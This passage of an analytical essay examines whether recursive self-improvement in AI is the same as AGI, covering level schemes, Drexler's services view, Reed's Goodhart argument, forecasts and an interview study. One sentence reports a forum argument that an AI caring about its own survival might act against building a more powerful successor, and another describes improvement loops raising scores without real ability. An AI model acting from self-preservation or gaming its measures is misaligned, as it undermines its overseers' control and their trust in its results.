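where X(k) is whatever the round changes, such as a harness or a model's weights, Φ(k) is feedback on how well it works, and I(k) is the improver, which proposes, tests and selects changes. The process becomes RSI when it also changes the improver. The formula doesn't depend on how many tasks the system can do. It could describe a chess program that keeps redesigning its own training and never learns anything except chess.

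For breadth, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, take their inspiration from a measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which is usually written

Υ(a) = Σ 2^(−K(t)) · V(a, t)

Here V(a, t) is how well agent a does at task t, and the sum runs over every task that a computer program could define. K(t) is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks count for more. Nobody can calculate this sum exactly, and Genewein and colleagues use it only as a guide. In practice they count a system as AGI if it reaches the median person's level on most cognitive tasks, a standard that a system could meet without ever changing.

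Several researchers have also proposed levels of self-improvement. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) distinguishes three. At the first level, a program modifies its own code without getting better, as a computer virus does when it rewrites itself to avoid detection. At the second, a program improves itself but soon reaches a limit. For example, an optimising compiler, which makes other programs run faster, can process its own code. It might become 20% more efficient the first time and 3% the second, but further passes soon change nothing. Only at the third level does a system get better at improving itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (July 2026) judged that no deployed system had convincingly reached this level.

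Other schemes measure autonomy. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an open model for maths and search, uses five levels. At level 4, AI plans and carries out research towards goals that people have set, and at level 5 it also chooses the goals. Only one of the paper's 99 ratings of AI development tasks was a 5, and no task was rated above level 4 overall.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes a scheme by Duan and colleagues that splits its top level, level 5, in two. A system reaches "structural" level 5 if later rounds inherit and use its changes to the improvement mechanism. It reaches "effective" level 5 only if those changes also produce better successors, on comparable budgets and with independent assessment. AIDE²'s ignition test for an effect of this kind was inconclusive.

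| Scheme | What separates the levels | Top level |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | What the system's changes to itself achieve | It gets better at improving itself |
| *ZGCM-1* | How much people direct the research | AI chooses the research goals |
| Duan and colleagues | How much of the improvement process the AI controls | AI revises the improvement mechanism |
| Liu and colleagues | What the process changes, from a single answer upwards | The improver itself changes |
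| Weco | Speed of improvement compared with people | Progress speeds up at constant effort |

None of these five schemes has a level that requires ability outside AI development, so a system could reach the top level of every one and still give poor legal advice.

A company's average level of automation can also be low when AI already leads every task in one line of research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) therefore recommends that companies report automation separately for each kind of task and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. Suppose a company has ten lines of research with ten tasks each. AI's share is 10% whether it leads one task in every line or all ten tasks in a single line, but only in the second case can a line run without people. Self-improvement could therefore begin in one line of research long before the company's AI was general.

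### Recursion without generality, and generality without recursion

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler argued that AI can improve recursively without an AGI agent. AI research consists of limited tasks, such as proposing a network design, writing code, training a model and testing the result. A separate AI service could perform each task and stop when it finished. Improving any one service would speed up the development of all the others, so the technology would improve itself even though no service rewrote itself or pursued a long-term goal of its own.

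*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) makes a similar argument from economics, that even a general AI trying to improve itself would do better to build a specialist for the job, for the same reasons that companies divide labour between people.

Drexler's argument separates RSI from a single general agent, but not from general ability, because Drexler expected the services together to cover nearly every task people want done. AI companies have taken a somewhat different route, using one broad model for many of the research tasks. OpenAI's Sol, for example, writes code and manages training runs. Drexler's argument still shows that a loop doesn't need a general agent if its parts together can do the research.

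General ability without recursion is even easier to find, since people have it and can't redesign their own brains. Most people also couldn't do frontier AI research, so a system that only matched the median person might be unable to improve itself. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* argues that AGI might reach at least a mild form of superintelligence without RSI. A general system might also be unwilling to build a successor. The forum post on easy and hard RSI suggests that an AI that cared about its own survival would have reason to help people slow the AI race, because a more powerful successor might not share its goals.

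The comparison with people has limits because software has advantages that people lack. Genewein and colleagues list exact copying, faster processing and direct sharing of what each copy learns. A company could run thousands of copies of a median-level AI and train some of them as researchers. Self-improvement would therefore be much easier for such an AI than for a person, though someone would still have to set up the process and the AI would still need some talent for the work.

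The table sorts the main examples. In it, "recursive" has the loose meaning that an improved system helps make the next one, and "general" means roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks.

| | Not general | General |
|---|---|---|
| Not recursive | AIDE, Meta Agent Search, the main run of AIDE² | A person; by loose definitions, a leading language model used alone |
| Recursive | The Self-Taught Optimizer, the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, hyperagents | An AI company, counting its staff and models together; Good's ultraintelligent machine, if anyone builds it |

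Some of these placements are debatable. *AGI is Here*, a forum post from February 2026, argues that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 meet the standard its author would have set in 2018, that a system can reason, plan, pursue goals and "meaningfully attempt" most human tasks. Attempting a task is much easier than doing it as well as the median person. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, defines AGI as having all the cognitive abilities that people have, which would leave only people in the top right.

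The systems at the bottom left also get some generality from the broad language models that write their changes, but their searches don't add to it. After 80 iterations, the Darwin Gödel Machine was better at fixing software, but its language model contained no more knowledge of medicine or law than before.

The recursive system in the bottom-right entry is an organisation, because people still supply much of the planning and judgement. Under the stricter meaning of recursion, few entries in the bottom row would clearly qualify. Hyperagents became better at making improvements, but only compared with a very crude starting version, and METR's estimate for Anthropic covers a single rise in the pace of research.

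### The case for a close link

Recursive self-improvement and AGI are different concepts, but building a complete AI researcher might require something close to AGI. A researcher quoted in Der Spiegel (2026) argues that a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would work out the intermediate steps on its own. People still choose most of those steps.

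The choice takes wide knowledge because the leading companies build models for general use. To make a model better at law, a researcher has to recognise good legal reasoning or know whom to ask. Someone also has to decide whether better legal reasoning is worth more than better coding, and whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug. An AI that did all this without people would probably satisfy several definitions of AGI. It wouldn't have to satisfy all of them. Human AI researchers do this work even though they are often poor negotiators and know little medicine, and they can hire people who have those skills.

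A second argument is that RSI would quickly lead to AGI even if it began in a system that wasn't AGI. Suppose we divide cognitive work into 100 kinds, and an AI matches the median person at 40 of them, including AI research. To count as AGI on Genewein and colleagues' definition, it has to match the median person at more than half. Becoming ten times better at AI research leaves the number at 40. But if the AI uses that skill to train a successor that matches the median person at eleven more kinds, the successor qualifies as AGI. Whether RSI soon leads to AGI depends on whether skill at AI research can be turned into skill at other kinds of work.

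*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes the belief that recursive self-improvement can produce superintelligence as almost the default story of AI progress. The scenario *AI 2027*, for instance, predicts that fully automated coding will lead within a year to systems far better than the best people at every cognitive task. Genewein and colleagues more cautiously treat recursive improvement as one of four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new methods and large groups of cooperating agents.

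### The Goodhart Singularity

Reed argues that automated AI research would not rapidly produce superintelligence across all fields, because AI becomes good at what it can practise. Leading models have had uneven abilities for years. They could do well on a bar exam without being able to work as a lawyer, and still lose at noughts and crosses. Reed also cites Mechanize, which makes training environments. An engineer there typically spends a week building one environment to fix one observed failure. This work would hardly be necessary if ability at AI research spread easily to other work.

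For most jobs, Reed continues, the data needed for practice don't exist. Programmers leave behind their code, but a negotiator leaves at most a few recollections and some advice. Training on such texts is like teaching a chess program from commentary without any games. A more efficient learning method would not help, even if a model learned a thousand times more from each example, because there are no examples to learn from.

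Reed has two objections to simulation, the obvious remedy. The first is that AI researchers in an isolated data centre could not tell whether their simulated practice was working. Software maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes to their code that automatic graders accept on the benchmark SWE-bench. If tests of programming are that unreliable, a test of how well a model would run for president is likely to be much worse. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target, so the loop would then keep raising scores without raising real ability.

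Reed's second objection, which comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that what customers want becomes known only when they choose between real products at real prices. No simulator, however intelligent, could supply that information in advance, because it doesn't exist yet. AI would therefore have to learn most work by doing it in the economy, which is slow and expensive. A business plan that takes a year to succeed or fail needs a year of testing, no matter how quickly the research goes.

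In a partial reply, Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI may overcome a shortage of training data fairly smoothly by learning from its own interactions, both in simulation and in the real world. Simulation has worked very well for games such as Go, where a program has the exact rules and can determine who won. It should also work for mathematics and much of engineering. But Reed says that learning from the real world will be necessary, so Genewein and colleagues concede much of the argument by relying on it.

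A better answer is that an AI doesn't need to know a job before it leaves the data centre if it can learn the job quickly afterwards. A new manager who has never run a particular company may be competent within a year. If automated researchers developed an AI that learned as efficiently as a person and shared each lesson among thousands of copies, a modest amount of real experience might be enough. Reed replies that nobody could choose the best learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. This seems the weakest step in the argument, because companies already have many such problems. They can withhold unfamiliar programming languages, new games or old business records from training, then measure how fast a model learns them. They also have customers, so the isolated data centre is partly hypothetical.

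The available evidence is mixed but somewhat favours Reed. In *PostTrainBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol did far better at function calling, where a program can check the answers, than at creative writing. But Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher in creative writing, which suggests that missing feedback isn't the only cause of the difference.

Reed's argument is also about superintelligence, which requires much more than AGI. Genewein and colleagues use that term only for a system that beats tens of thousands of coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem. Matching the median person in most fields takes far less practice, and in many of these fields companies can buy data or hire experts to grade the results. The argument is therefore a weaker reason to doubt that RSI would lead to AGI than to doubt that it would lead to superintelligence within a year.

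We should treat RSI as a possible cause of AGI, and probably a strong one, but not as the same thing. How quickly RSI would lead to AGI depends on how much real-world experience each field needs, which nobody has measured.

### What the equation does to forecasts

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a much broader milestone, when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens in the 21st century, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predicting events) expected it in 2047.

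The dates are 19 and 22 years apart, but they don't contradict each other. One is a company's target and the others are forecasts. The word "every" also makes the broad milestone much harder, because the slowest occupation sets the date. Suppose there are 100 occupations and AI has a 95% chance of mastering each by a certain year. If these chances were independent, the probability that it had mastered all of them would be

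0.95^100 ≈ 0.006

or 0.6%. In reality the chances are linked, since a better model helps in many occupations at once, so the true figure would be higher. It would still be well below 95%.

AI research is a mainly non-physical occupation, so AI must outperform 90th-percentile AI researchers by the time it reaches the broad milestone, and might do so decades earlier. Someone who equates RSI with AGI could read OpenAI's target as a promise of AGI by 2028, or read the median of 2050 as a sign that automated AI research is decades away. The second mistake is more dangerous, because a government that made it might not prepare for rapid AI progress until that progress had begun.

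Anyone who accepts both the 2028 target and the default story should expect the broad milestone by about 2030. A forecaster who says 2050 must doubt one of them, but the medians don't show which. Researchers could find out by asking the same people for two dates, one for the full automation of AI research and one for AI that can do all non-physical work. The gap between the dates would measure how closely each person links RSI to general ability. Toner recommends that people name the milestone they have in mind instead of saying "AGI", and lists fully automated AI research separately from AI that is as adaptable as people.

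### Interviews with 25 researchers

The closest thing to such a survey is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026). In August and September 2025 they interviewed seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies, nine academics and five others. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

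Seventeen interviewees expected much the same path, with AI first becoming very good at coding and then taking over more and more of the research. Most of those at leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Sixteen interviewees gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, including limited compute (mentioned in 11 interviews) and limited data (in five). The study inconsistently reports that all but one interviewee accepted the possibility of RSI and that two clearly dismissed it.

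Fifteen participants distinguished between running experiments and coming up with good ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was recognising which ideas are good. The need for that kind of judgement could make an AI that can do all of a researcher's work almost as hard to build as AGI.

Some answers also concern whether progress in AI research would spread to other fields. One researcher at a leading company came close to equating RSI with general progress, saying that it "just feels like it improves all capabilities across the board". Another, whose view resembles Reed's, thought the companies would gain more by selling AI to the rest of the world than by automating everything themselves, because they know so little about other fields.

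Company and university researchers may disagree because those at companies have better information. They see unreleased models, and one said that earlier objections had "turned out to be false". The split could also reflect who chooses to work in each place and the incentives there. Participants described scepticism as part of academic culture, and some noted that companies have investors to impress. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, also thinks the competitive atmosphere around the leading laboratories amplifies worries about AI.

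We can't use these numbers to estimate what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and many of the 25 who accepted had published on related subjects or were recruited through personal contacts. One author alone coded the themes, and Claude helped classify the answers. The researchers defined an intelligence explosion for participants as AI building better AI "faster and better than the last time", so acceleration was part of the question. The interviews took place before Claude Mythos Preview and the other models of 2026, so some participants may since have changed their minds.
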